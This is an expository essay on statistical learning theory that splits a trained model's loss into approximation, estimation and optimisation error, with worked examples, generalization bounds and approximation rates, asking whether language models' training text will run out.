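# Whether training data will run out: estimation error, approximation error and the limits of a fixed corpus

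## The parts of a trained model's error

In machine learning, a model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets from examples during training. A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of one) that could come next. Its examples, called training data, are mostly text written by people. That text is finite, so developers will eventually run out if they keep training on more of it. How much that would matter depends on why trained models make errors, because more text can remove only the part of the error caused by too little data.

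Chinchilla, an older model that DeepMind trained in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 per parameter. Meta's smaller Llama 3 8B, also an older model, had about 1,900 per parameter, according to van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Large Language Models*. These token counts can include repeats. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, report that Chinchilla's training run went through its copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times and covered only about an eighth of its code from GitHub. It is therefore useful to distinguish three counts: the unique tokens in the corpus (U), the number of passes over them, or epochs (R), and the total tokens processed in training (D = UR). Learning theory uses a fourth, the number of independent samples (n). Neighbouring tokens in a text depend heavily on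 one another, so D can't simply replace n in a theoretical result.

Training also needs a score, called the loss. For language models, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 nats when that probability is one half, about 4.6 nats when it is 1%, and zero when the model is certain of the right token. Training lowers the average loss over the training data, which is called the training loss. The population loss is the average over fresh data from the same source. Nobody can compute it exactly, because the source could go on producing text forever, but developers estimate it on text that they kept out of training. The population loss is the one to explain, because a model that had merely memorised its corpus would have a training loss near zero but a high population loss.

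### Splitting the loss by subtraction

The population loss splits into four parts once one compares four predictors.

The perfect predictor, f\*, gives every token its true probability. It still has a loss, called the irreducible loss, E, because text is not fully predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues call E the "entropy of natural text" and estimate it from curve fits at 1.69 nats per token, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among five or six equally likely tokens.

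An architecture of a given size can represent only some functions. The set of functions it can represent is its model class, F, and the best predictor in that class is f_F. With unlimited data and flawless training, the model would reach f_F but could not do better.

Real training has only n examples, so at best it finds f_n, the function in the class with the lowest loss on those examples. Training usually stops before reaching f_n, so the resulting model is a fourth function, f̃.

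Writing L for the population loss:

$$L(\tilde f) = \underbrace{L(f^*)}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{L(f_F) - L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{L(f_n) - L(f_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{L(\tilde f) - L(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Everything on the right cancels except L(f̃), so the equation holds for any model and any loss. Approximation error is what the model loses because its class is too small. Estimation error is what it loses because a finite sample pointed to the wrong member of the class. Optimisation error is the further loss from stopping short. The split into approximation and estimation goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in the 1970s, and Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added the optimisation term. They also set out how the terms typically move:

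| Change | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model class | falls | rises | no fixed direction | rises |
| More examples | unchanged | falls | no fixed direction | rises |
| Looser stopping rule | unchanged | unchanged | rises | falls |

Estimation error tends to rise with the size of the model class, but this tendency can reverse for very large neural networks. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) describe this pattern, called double descent, in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. Error on fresh data climbs until the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example, then falls again as the model grows further. A larger model trained on a fixed corpus therefore won't necessarily do worse.

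The optimisation term can be negative, because the function with the lowest training loss has partly fitted random features of its sample, and a run that stops early may do better on fresh data. Lavie and colleagues therefore treat the length of training as a statistical choice as well as a computational one. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, avoid negative values by measuring optimisation error on the training loss. Their terms then no longer add up to the population loss and only bound it from above. On average, the loss in excess of E is at most the approximation error, plus twice the largest gap between training and population loss for any function in the class, plus the optimisation error. Most theorems give bounds of this kind, which can be much larger than the actual error.

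Researchers studying language models often use three terms instead of four. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a typical run makes a single pass over its data and so never reaches f_n. They combine estimation and optimisation error into one term, which shrinks as the number of training tokens grows. This simplification loses little as long as every token is new, because each additional training step also adds data. Once a developer has to reuse text, further passes can reduce the optimisation error, but they add nothing to the sample.

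Bottou and Bousquet call a learning problem large-scale if the binding limit is computing time, and small-scale if it is the number of examples. A language-model developer with more text than it has the computing time to process therefore has a large-scale problem. Once it has used up the text, it has a small-scale problem, even if the corpus contains trillions of tokens. In a small-scale problem there is, in principle, time to train until the optimisation error is insignificant, leaving only approximation and estimation error.

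### Why this is not bias and variance

Approximation and estimation error are closely related to the older terms bias and variance. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) more precisely calls the two pairs "qualitatively similar" but not the same. Some respectable textbooks equate them. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008), for example, says that statisticians call the estimation error variance and the approximation error bias.

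Bias and variance are defined by imagining the same kind of model trained on many different samples. Bias is the distance from the average of the models' predictions to the perfect predictor, and variance is the scatter of the individual models around that average. Brown and Ali (2024) showed in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* that bias equals the approximation error plus one part of the estimation error, while variance equals the other part plus the optimisation error. This relation is exact for a family of losses that includes squared error and, up to a constant, the language-model loss.

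The complication arises because the averaged model may lie outside the class. For example, if every function in the class is flat except for a single step, the average of two that step at different places has two steps. No function in the class can reproduce that average, and it may fit better than any of them. The bias is then smaller than the approximation error. When Brown and Ali fitted regression trees of increasing depth to artificial data, they found that past a depth of six the bias had fallen to zero but the approximation error had not. A low bias is therefore poor evidence that a model is large enough. The effect is also a reason to average several trained models, which a developer can do even when no new data are coming.

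### A straight line through a parabola

We can calculate the terms in a small example. Suppose the inputs x are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and y equals x² plus random noise with mean zero and a deliberately large variance of 1. The loss is the squared error, and the model class is the set of straight lines.

A perfect predictor would answer x² and still suffer the noise, so the irreducible loss is 1. By symmetry the best straight line is flat, at the average height of the parabola, which is 1/3. Its mean squared distance from the parabola is the average of x⁴ minus the square of the average of x²:

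$$\tfrac{1}{5} - \tfrac{1}{9} = \tfrac{4}{45} \approx 0.089$$

That is the approximation error. The sample size appears nowhere in the calculation, and a million points would leave the 0.089 where it is.

Someone with n noisy points has to estimate the best line by least squares. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) derives that, for this kind of class, the extra loss is the mean squared distance between the estimated line and the best one. When n is large, its average is about 2.23/n. Most of that, 2/n, comes from the noise, whose variance counts once for each of the line's two parameters. The rest comes from the curvature of the parabola, which disturbs the fit much as extra noise would. Least squares has an exact solution, so there is no optimisation error.

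The last column below gives the loss for a larger class, the set of all parabolas. This class has three parameters, no approximation error, and an estimation error of about 3/n.

| Points | Approximation error, line | Estimation error, line | Total loss, line | Total loss, parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.223 | 1.312 | 1.300 |
| 25 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 1.178 | 1.120 |
| 100 | 0.089 | 0.022 | 1.111 | 1.030 |
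| 1,000 | 0.089 | 0.002 | 1.091 | 1.003 |

With ten points, ten more would lower the line's loss by about 0.11. Switching to parabolas would lower it by about 0.01, and probably less, because the large-sample formula understates the error of small samples, especially for the class with more parameters. With a hundred points, switching would lower the loss by 0.081, compared with 0.011 for adding another hundred points.

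The line fitted to ten points is *estimation-limited*, because more data would lower its loss more than a larger model class would. The line fitted to a hundred points is *approximation-limited*, because a larger class would now help more. For language models, a fair comparison is between doubling the data and doubling the parameters. By the usual approximation, which *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also uses, the computation in a training run is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so doubling either one doubles the computation.

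Lavie and colleagues classify problems by which error term dominates, pairing limited data with estimation error and limited parameters with approximation error. Adding more of the resource paired with the dominant term usually reduces the error most, but not always, because the two terms can fall at different rates. Suppose the approximation error is 0.3 and falls by 5% with each doubling of the model, while the estimation error is 0.1 and halves with each doubling of the data. Doubling the data then reduces the error by 0.05 and doubling the model reduces it by only 0.015, even though the approximation error is three times as large.

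### Two ways to run out of data

"Running out of data" can describe two quite different situations.

A model of fixed size is *saturated* when more data exist but no longer help it. The line fitted to 1,000 points is nearly saturated, since unlimited further points would lower its loss by only 0.002. Reducing the loss further requires a larger model, and the existing data are enough to train one well.

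*Scarcity* means that more data would help but nobody can get them. The line fitted to ten points is in this state if no more points are available. A larger class does not replace the missing points, but outside knowledge sometimes can. Lavie and colleagues recommend building known symmetries into the model when data are short. In the line example, someone who knew that the curve was symmetric about zero could drop the slope and fit only a height. The approximation error would stay at 0.089, because the best line was already flat, and the estimation error from ten points would fall by half, to about 0.11.

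The same corpus can saturate a small model and leave a large one short of data. The number of tokens in the world, which is hard to estimate, does not by itself determine whether a model is saturated or short of data. A model trained on 1,900 tokens per parameter is presumably closer to saturation than a similar model trained on 20, but neither ratio is proof of saturation.

This distinction bears on an argument by Miñoza, Legara and Monterola (2026) in *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning*. The paper treats neural networks as solutions of a certain differential equation, and an appendix draws out what this implies for a dataset of fixed size, "the internet fully crawled". They argue that a model is then limited instead by the network's width, which is the number of neurons in a layer, and by the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is the number of independent directions in which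 the data vary. Photographs of one object on a turntable may have a million pixels each, but if only the angle changes, their intrinsic dimension is one.

In support, Miñoza and colleagues observe that doubling the data gains almost nothing once the dataset is large enough for the width of the network. This is saturation, which could occur with half the internet still uncrawled. Scarcity occurs when the whole internet has been crawled but models could still have learned from more text. The conclusion about width follows easily under saturation, because the estimation error has shrunk to almost nothing and only the approximation error is left to reduce. If text is scarce, a substantial estimation error remains, and it is much less clear that a wider network would reduce it. Whether the argument holds for language models therefore depends on whether most of the improvement still possible when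 the human text is used up would come from reducing approximation error, which a larger model can do, or estimation error, which would take more text.

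## How estimation error falls with data when the model class is fixed

How soon a model of fixed size becomes saturated depends on how fast its estimation error falls as data are added. The two most important rates are 1/√n and 1/n, where n is the amount of data, and the difference between them is large over trillions of tokens. Halving the error takes four times the data at the first rate and twice the data at the second.

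### A bound for a finite class

Any model stored on a computer belongs to a finite class, because each parameter can take only finitely many values. Consider first a single function f, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Let L_n(f) be its training loss on n independent examples and L(f) its population loss. If the loss on each example lies in an interval of length Δ, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by more than t:

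$$P\big(|L_n(f)-L(f)|>t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2/\Delta^2}$$

With a thousand examples and Δ = 1, for instance, the chance of a difference above 0.05 is at most 1.3%.

This does not yet cover a trained model, because training selects the function by its loss on those same examples. In a large class some functions will fit the sample well by luck, and training favours them. The remedy is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Summing over all |F| functions in the class multiplies the right-hand side by |F|. Setting the result equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for t gives

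$$t=\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln|F|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class now has a training loss within t of its population loss. Statisticians call this uniform convergence, and it limits the estimation error. The population loss of f_n, the function with the lowest training loss, is at most its training loss plus t. That training loss is no higher than the training loss of f_F, the function in the class with the lowest population loss. The training loss of f_F is at most its population loss plus t. So the estimation error, which is the population loss of f_n minus that of f_F, is at most 2t.

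The bound can be small even for very large classes because it depends on |F| only through its logarithm. One billion 16-bit parameters allow at most 2 to the power of 16 billion functions, so ln|F| is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰. With 15 trillion independent samples, t is about 0.019 times the range of the loss, and the bound on the estimation error is about 0.04 times the range. (A more careful argument nearly halves this bound, since f_F does not depend on the sample and needs no union bound.) But the bound grows with the square root of the parameter count. For a trillion parameters it would be 1.2 times the range, which is too large to constrain the error.

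The language-model loss is unbounded, because a model could give the correct token a probability of zero. The usual fix is to mix the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a 10% share, the loss spans about 13 nats, and mixing raises it by at most 0.11 nats. The billion-parameter bound is then about half a nat per token.

### Text does not consist of independent samples

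Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples, but the tokens in a text depend on one another. For example, once an article has named its subject, many of its later words carry little new information.

One way to account for this is to discount the token count. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran, 2026) studies sequences in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones. Its bound divides the number of tokens by a quantity based on the mixing time, which is roughly how many tokens must pass before the starting point stops mattering. If that quantity were 1,000, then 15 trillion tokens would count as 15 billion, and the 0.04 above would become 1.2. The bound also worsens as the model's context gets longer, because each token then affects more predictions. In an experiment on short children's stories,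 Kavian and colleagues found that longer contexts lowered the loss on both training and fresh text, but lowered the training loss more.

Another option is to treat whole documents as the independent examples. There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the bound is useful only if something much smaller replaces ln|F|, such as the length of a compressed description. Suppose that every function has its own binary codeword, and that no codeword is the beginning of another. We can then give a function with an L-bit codeword a share 2^−L of the failure probability, since the shares add up to at most one. In the bound, L ln 2 replaces ln|F|, so a model that compresses well gets a tight bound even if its class is vast. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) used extreme compression to obtain the first bounds for language-model pretraining that were better than random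 guessing. However, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this compression made the models write ungrammatical text.

Lotfi and colleagues found a way to use the number of tokens as the sample size. At each position in the text, they compare the model's actual loss with the loss it would have on average if the next token were drawn again after the same preceding text. These differences average zero whatever came before, so their running sum is a martingale. Azuma's inequality bounds such sums, much as Hoeffding's inequality bounds sums of independent samples. They applied the result to Meta's LLaMA2 models, stored at two bits per parameter, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. Converted to nats, the upper bound on the loss was 2.97 per token for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.43 for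 the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with a loss of 10.38 for random guessing. Larger models fitted the data better, but the 70-billion-parameter model had a weaker bound because its description was longer. The bounds cover only contexts that occur in the dataset.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives a tighter bound by taking into account how much the loss actually varies from token to token, instead of assuming that it varies as widely as its range allows. Let C be the length of the model's description, in nats, divided by the number of training tokens. The largest term of this bound is proportional to C, instead of √C as in the earlier one. In the paper's worked example, with three bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, C is about 0.1 and the gap between training and expected loss is at most about 1.8 nats,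 compared with a training loss of around 2 nats. If the model stays fixed while the data grow, C falls as 1/D. With 200 tokens per parameter and everything else unchanged, the same formula limits the gap to about 0.4 nats.

The tightest of these bounds use a description whose length does not depend on the parameter count. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) trains a student model on text sampled from its own predictions, and a teacher model chooses which samples to use. Anyone who knows the student's starting point and the random seed can rebuild it from a record of these choices, and each choice takes few bits to record where the two models' predictions already agree. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the record took about one bit per parameter, and less for larger models. With the data fixed at 2 billion tokens, the bound improved with model size, whereas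 a bound based on ln|F| can only get worse. The size of the class is therefore a poor guide to how much a large network will overfit. The guarantee applies to the student, though, not to a model trained in the ordinary way.

All of these results bound the gap between training loss and expected loss, which is not the same as estimation error. Finzi and colleagues note that this gap tends to be very small for language models trained with little repetition. This is expected because, in a single pass, the model predicts each token before training on it and so has little opportunity to overfit. Even when the gap is small, the model's expected loss could be much higher than that of the best model in its class.

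### When the error falls as 1/n

Estimation error often falls faster than the square-root rate, because choosing between two functions requires only the difference between their losses. If two functions nearly agree, their losses are nearly equal on every example, and most of the noise cancels. Suppose a function's average loss is ε higher than the best function's, and the difference in loss has variance cε for some constant c. Averaged over n examples, the difference has a standard deviation of √(cε/n). The worse function can look as good as the best one by chance only if ε is at most about √(cε/n), which means at most about c/n.

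Linear regression shows this rate exactly. Let the outcome be a linear function of k Gaussian features plus independent noise of variance σ², and let n be larger than k + 1. The least-squares coefficients scatter around the true ones because of the noise. Averaging the resulting error over training samples and new examples gives

$$\text{estimation error}=\frac{\sigma^2k}{n-k-1}$$

With 100 features and a noise variance of 1, the error is about 1.01 at 200 samples, 0.33 at 400, 0.11 at 1,000 and 0.01 at 10,000. Doubling the samples cuts the error by more than half when samples are scarce, and by almost exactly half when they are plentiful. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) shows that no method can guarantee an error below σ²k/n for all true coefficients, whatever the distribution of the features, so Gaussian features are close to the easiest case. The formula breaks down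 as n approaches k, and networks with more parameters than data need a different analysis.

For the log loss used in language modelling, the corresponding result is an approximation for large n. Write θ\* for the best parameter values in the class and θ̂ for the values that minimise the training loss. Near its minimum the population loss is roughly a quadratic bowl, so

$$L(\hat\theta)-L(\theta^*)\approx\tfrac12(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$$

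where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the population loss at θ\*. The random error in θ̂ comes from the gradient of the loss, which varies from example to example. If J is the covariance matrix of that gradient at θ\*, the average excess loss is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1}J)}{2n}$$

When the model is well specified, meaning the class contains the perfect predictor, J equals H. The trace is then k, the number of parameters, and the excess loss is k/(2n) nats.

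If the model is misspecified, J and H differ, and the trace replaces k. Suppose a regression model assumes Gaussian noise of variance 1 when the true variance is 4. The estimation error is then 4k/(2n), four times what it would be if the assumed variance were correct. With a true variance of ¼, it would be a quarter of k/(2n). The line fitted to a parabola is also misspecified, which is why its estimation error was 2.23/n rather than 2/n. The error still falls as 1/n in all these cases, provided that the best parameters are unique and the expected loss curves upward in every direction around them.

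An error bound for a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can also have a 1/n term. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) prove this in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, for artificial text whose word probabilities combine general rules of language with a hidden context particular to each document. Up to logarithmic factors, the estimation part of their bound is the size of the model divided by the number of documents. The bound also has approximation terms that remain however many documents there are, and one of these shrinks as the network gets wider. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it gives the rate at which the estimation term falls but not a numerical value for the loss. Kong and colleagues describe their model of text as a starting point for analysis, not a realistic generator.

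For a billion parameters and 15 trillion samples, k/(2n) is about 0.00003 nats. The finite-class bound for the same numbers was half a nat, about 15,000 times as large. Neither is a good estimate for a real language model. The finite-class bound covers the worst case, while k/(2n) assumes a well-specified model with a unique optimum. Neural networks don't have a unique optimum, because many different parameter settings produce the same function.

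### Fixing the source of the data

Another peculiarity of worst-case rates is that the worst case can change as the sample grows. A classical result on noise-free yes-or-no classification covers the hardest data source for each sample size n. The error is then proportional to 1/n if the class's VC dimension, a measure of its complexity, is finite. Otherwise there is no guarantee. But a developer has one data source and collects more from it. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) therefore fixes the source first and analyzes how the error falls as n grows, with constants that may differ from source to source. It proves that, apart from trivial classes, only three best possible rates exist.

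Some classes, such as finite ones, allow an exponential rate. Let ε be the smallest error rate among the imperfect functions in a finite class F. The chance that a given imperfect function classifies all n examples correctly is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the chance that any of them does is at most |F|(1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

Other classes allow only a *linear* rate, 1/n. One example is the set of thresholds on the real line, where every number above some unknown cut-off is labelled yes. The cut-off lies between the nearest examples on either side, and the gap between them typically shrinks like 1/n. If only whole numbers can occur, the rate becomes exponential, because the learner makes no more mistakes once it has seen the nearest whole number on each side of the cut-off.

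The remaining classes require *arbitrarily slow* rates. One of them is the class of all measurable functions, which has essentially no restrictions. Its error still goes to zero for every source, but for any given rate, there is a source for which the error falls more slowly. Assuming that the function is smooth restores a definite rate, though often a slow one.

Which of the three rates applies depends on how long an opponent could keep the learner guessing. The opponent asks a sequence of yes-or-no questions, choosing each in light of the earlier answers, so that both yes and no always remain consistent with some function in the class. If no such sequence can go on forever, the rate is exponential. If one can, the rate is linear, unless the opponent can also ask ever larger batches of questions with every combination of answers remaining possible, in which case learning can be arbitrarily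 slow. Choosing a function that fits the training data does not always achieve the best rate. Bousquet and colleagues give classes for which an exponential rate is possible but some methods of this kind are arbitrarily slow.

Bousquet and colleagues' theorem assumes that the class contains functions with error arbitrarily close to zero. No class meets this condition for text, because even a perfect predictor cannot know the next token for certain, although they expect similar results to hold more generally. Even without noise, a rate that holds only eventually may be of little practical use. The class of billion-parameter models is finite, so its rate would be exponential, but if ε were 1%, the bound |F|(1 − ε)ⁿ would fall below one only after about 1.1 trillion examples.

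### What small networks do in practice

The theory above covers networks only under strong assumptions. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) argues that a fixed network's loss should approach its infinite-data limit at a rate of 1/D, where D here is the number of training examples. The argument resembles the quadratic-bowl one, but it needs neither a well-specified model nor complete training. As D grows, the training loss approaches the population loss, with a variance proportional to 1/D. If the training procedure responds smoothly to such small changes, the average test loss should differ from its limit by an amount proportional to that variance. The paper calls this regime variance-limited.

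To test it, they trained networks of roughly a thousand parameters on standard image-classification datasets, shrinking the images to keep the networks that small. Most of the networks had three layers of eight neurons. They used many more training examples than parameters and computed each training step on the full dataset, with a low learning rate and no penalty on large weights. Each point on their curves averages results from 20 random draws of the training set. The exponent was close to 1 across several datasets, architectures and loss functions.

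Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, could not reproduce this. They found exponents of about 0.5 for small fixed networks on three of the same image datasets. They used Adam, a different training algorithm, and suggest that differences in learning rate and initialisation may explain the disagreement.

Exponents like these also depend on what limiting value one subtracts from the loss before fitting. In the example of the line and the parabola, the estimation error falls exactly as 1/n in the large-sample formula. But the loss in excess of the irreducible part also includes the fixed approximation error, so it falls only from 0.312 to 0.111 between 10 and 100 points. Fitting a power law to those two values without subtracting the approximation error would give an exponent of 0.45. The experiments therefore make a 1/n rate plausible for small networks with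 plenty of data, but they don't establish it as a general rule. Bahri and colleagues think that networks in practical use are usually closer to a different regime, with smaller exponents that depend on the data.

### Where more data stop helping

Suppose that a fixed class has approximation error A and that its estimation error is c/n. Its loss is then

$$L(n)=E+A+\frac{c}{n}$$

Each doubling of the data halves the distance to the floor, E + A, and never reduces the floor itself. The two errors are equal when

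$$n^*=\frac{c}{A}$$

If the estimation error falls as c/nᵖ instead, the balance point is (c/A) to the power 1/p.

Suppose a regression uses 100 Gaussian features and the noise variance is 1. The outcome also depends on other Gaussian features, which the model omits. These are independent of the 100, and including them would lower the squared error by 0.01, which is the approximation error. The omitted features act as extra noise, so the effective noise variance is 1.01. With n samples, the estimation error is then 101/(n − 101), which equals the approximation error at about 10,200 samples.

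The table compares this with the earlier examples. The approximation error of 0.1 nats in the last two rows is an assumption for illustration.

| Model class | Estimation error | Approximation error | Balance point n\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, fitted to a parabola | 2.23/n | 0.089 | 25 |
| Regression on 100 features | 101/(n − 101) | 0.01 | 10,200 |
| A billion parameters, k/(2n) formula | 5 × 10⁸/n | 0.1 nats | 5 billion |
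| A billion parameters, finite-class bound | at most 1.9 × 10⁶/√n | 0.1 nats | at most 380 trillion |

For the billion-parameter model, the balance point could be five samples per parameter or 380,000, depending on the assumed rate. An upper bound guarantees that the estimation error is no larger than A by 380,000 samples per parameter, but the error may have fallen below A long before that. Such bounds therefore cannot show that a language model is still short of data.

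More data also remains useful for some time after n\*. If estimation error falls as 1/n, doubling the data at n\* removes a quarter of the loss above E. At ten times n\*, doubling the data lowers the loss by 5% of A, and at fifty times n\*, by 1% of A. For the straight line, fifty times n\* is about 1,250 samples.

Miñoza and colleagues are thus right that doubling the data eventually gains a network of fixed width almost nothing. But n\* is specific to a model class, and it rises quickly as the class grows, because a larger class usually has a larger c as well as a smaller A. In the k/(2n) formula, a model with ten times the parameters and half the approximation error needs twenty times the data to reach its balance point. A corpus fifty times the smaller model's n\* would therefore be only two and a half times the larger model's. How far a fixed corpus can support wider networks depends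 on how quickly A falls as they grow.

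## How approximation error depends on model size and on the dimension of the data

How fast approximation error falls as a model grows depends mainly on the function the model has to represent, especially the function's smoothness and number of independent inputs. Doubling the model can halve the error when the function has one input, but halving the error can take tens of millions of times as many neurons when the function has 26 inputs and is continuous but not smooth.

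### Covering a region with cells

A function f is *Lipschitz* if some constant λ satisfies

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le\lambda\,|x-y|\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and }y$$

The slope of a λ-Lipschitz function never exceeds λ. For example, if the temperature along a road never changes by more than two degrees per kilometre, temperature is a Lipschitz function of position with λ = 2.

If a function f on the interval from 0 to 1 changes by at most λ per unit of distance, we can approximate it by dividing the interval into w equal cells and using the value of f at the left end of each cell for the whole cell. No point is further than 1/w from the left end of its cell, so the error is at most λ/w. A network with one hidden layer can reproduce this step function exactly, because each neuron can switch on at the start of one cell and add the change in height. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation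 Theory for Neural Networks*, use this construction to prove that a width of λ/ε, rounded up, is enough for an error of at most ε.

With d inputs the interval becomes a d-dimensional cube. If w cells of side h fill it, then w = h⁻ᵈ, so h is w to the power −1/d. Using the value at the centre of each cell, the worst point is a corner, at a distance of h√d/2, and therefore

$$\text{largest error}\le\frac{\lambda\sqrt d}{2}\,w^{-1/d}$$

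Halving this bound means halving h, which splits every cell into 2ᵈ smaller ones. That takes 32 times as many cells for d = 5 and about 67 million times as many for d = 26. Doubling the number of cells lowers the bound by 13% for d = 5 but only 2.6% for d = 26. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a network with two hidden layers that imitates such a grid. The number of neurons it needs is of the same order as the number of cells.

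No method achieves a better rate for all Lipschitz functions. We can place a cone of slope λ in every cell, pointing up or down, with its base just fitting inside the cell and its height therefore λh/2. The choices of direction give 2ʷ different functions, all Lipschitz with constant λ, and any two differ by λh at the centre of some cell. No single approximation can be closer than λh/2 to both, so a method with a smaller error would need at least 2ʷ different approximations, and therefore at least w bits to specify which one to use.

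The argument uses the number of bits rather than the number of parameters, because one parameter of unlimited precision can hold any amount of information. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, give the example θ₁cos(θ₂cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)), where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With suitable values of its three parameters, this formula can approximate any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 as closely as desired. They also discuss very deep networks whose error falls with the parameter count at twice the classical exponent, but this advantage disappears when they count bits. Language models store each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so their bit count is proportional to their parameter count and the classical limit applies to both.

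### Smoother functions

A constant value in each cell is a crude fit for a function whose slope changes gradually. A straight-line fit in each cell leaves an error of order h². If the function has s bounded derivatives, a polynomial of degree s − 1 in each cell leaves an error of order hˢ, and so

$$\text{error}\propto w^{-s/d}$$

Halving the error now takes 2 to the power d/s times as many cells:

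| Bounded derivatives, s | Increase in cells, d = 5 | Increase in cells, d = 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 67 million |
| 2 | 5.7 | 8,192 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 91 |

The exponent depends only on the ratio of smoothness to dimension. The dimension still affects the constant, because with 26 inputs a linear fit needs 27 coefficients per cell and a quadratic fit needs 378. Mukherjee and Talukdar credit Mhaskar with showing in 1996 that networks with one hidden layer achieve the best possible order of error for functions with a given number of derivatives.

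The rest of this section mostly uses squared error, because a language model's loss above E behaves like a squared error when the predicted probabilities are nearly right. Squaring doubles the exponent to 2s/d. For a Lipschitz function, halving the squared error takes 5.7 times as many cells when d = 5 and 8,192 times as many when d = 26.

### Barron's rate and its price

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved a rate whose exponent does not contain d at all. The theorem treats the function as a sum of waves. Let f̂(ω) be the amplitude of the wave with frequency vector ω, and define

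$$C_f=\int|\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega$$

This number is large when the function contains strong waves of high frequency. On a ball of radius r, a network with one hidden layer of w neurons can then achieve

$$\text{mean squared error}\le\frac{(2rC_f)^2}{w}$$

Doubling the width halves the bound in any dimension.

The proof approximates the function by sampling neurons at random. Apart from a constant, a function with finite C_f is an average over infinitely many neurons, each scaled to a height of at most about 2rC_f. Averaging w neurons drawn at random from the right distribution gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of a single draw divided by w. As in an opinion poll, the error depends on the sample size and the spread of the values, and hardly at all on the size of the population. Since the bound holds on average over random draws, at least one set of w neurons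 must satisfy it.

This works only if the neurons can adapt to the function. Barron proved that if w basis functions are fixed in advance and only their coefficients can be adjusted, then for any choice of basis, some function with the same bound on C_f leaves a squared error at least on the order of w^(−2/d). This happens because there are exponentially many independent waves of roughly the same frequency pointing in different directions, and a small fixed basis can't approximate most of them well.

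Barron's rate applies only to functions with a finite C_f. A finite C_f requires bounded first derivatives, but these are not sufficient. One sufficient condition is that all partial derivatives up to order s be square-integrable, where s is the smallest whole number above 1 + d/2. When d = 26, s is 15, and the classical exponent 2s/d would be 30/26, slightly better than Barron's exponent of 1. Some less smooth functions also have a finite C_f, and for them Barron's rate is better than the classical one.

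The error bound can also depend on dimension through C_f. The product cos(x₁)cos(x₂)···cos(x_d) has C_f = √d, so on a ball of radius 1 with d = 26 the squared error is at most 104/w. Suppose each cosine is replaced by cos(x) − ⅓cos(3x), rescaled so that its largest value is still 1. The wave amplitudes for one coordinate then add up to √2 instead of 1, and these totals multiply across the d coordinates. This makes C_f at least 2^(d/2)·√d, and its square at least 1.7 billion for d = 26. Barron warns that C_f is often exponentially large in d, but gives many examples where it grows only like √d or d.

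Mao and Xu conclude that dimension-free rates come from choosing a smaller set of target functions, which takes fewer bits to describe, and not from a special power of neural networks. Barron's theorem would imply that language models improve steadily with width if the function that predicts text had a moderate C_f, but it is hard to check whether it does.

### Choosing the size for a given amount of data

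So far the function was known and the only question was how well a model of a given size could represent it. Suppose now that there are n independent noisy examples with noise variance σ². Each of the w cells contains about n/w examples, and averaging them leaves an estimation error of about σ²w/n. Adding the squared approximation error gives

$$\text{excess loss}\approx a\,w^{-2s/d}+\frac{\sigma^2w}{n}$$

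for some constant a. With polynomials in the cells, the second term has a larger constant but the same form. The best number of cells and the resulting loss are

$$w^*\propto n^{d/(2s+d)},\qquad\text{excess loss}\propto n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$$

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, showed that no method can guarantee a better exponent than this one for every function with s derivatives. The best rate that can be guaranteed for every function in a class is called the minimax rate. With s = 1, halving the loss takes about 11 times as much data for d = 5 and 16,384 times as much for d = 26. This rate is slower than the 1/n rate for a fixed model class because the model class has to grow with the data to keep reducing the approximation error.

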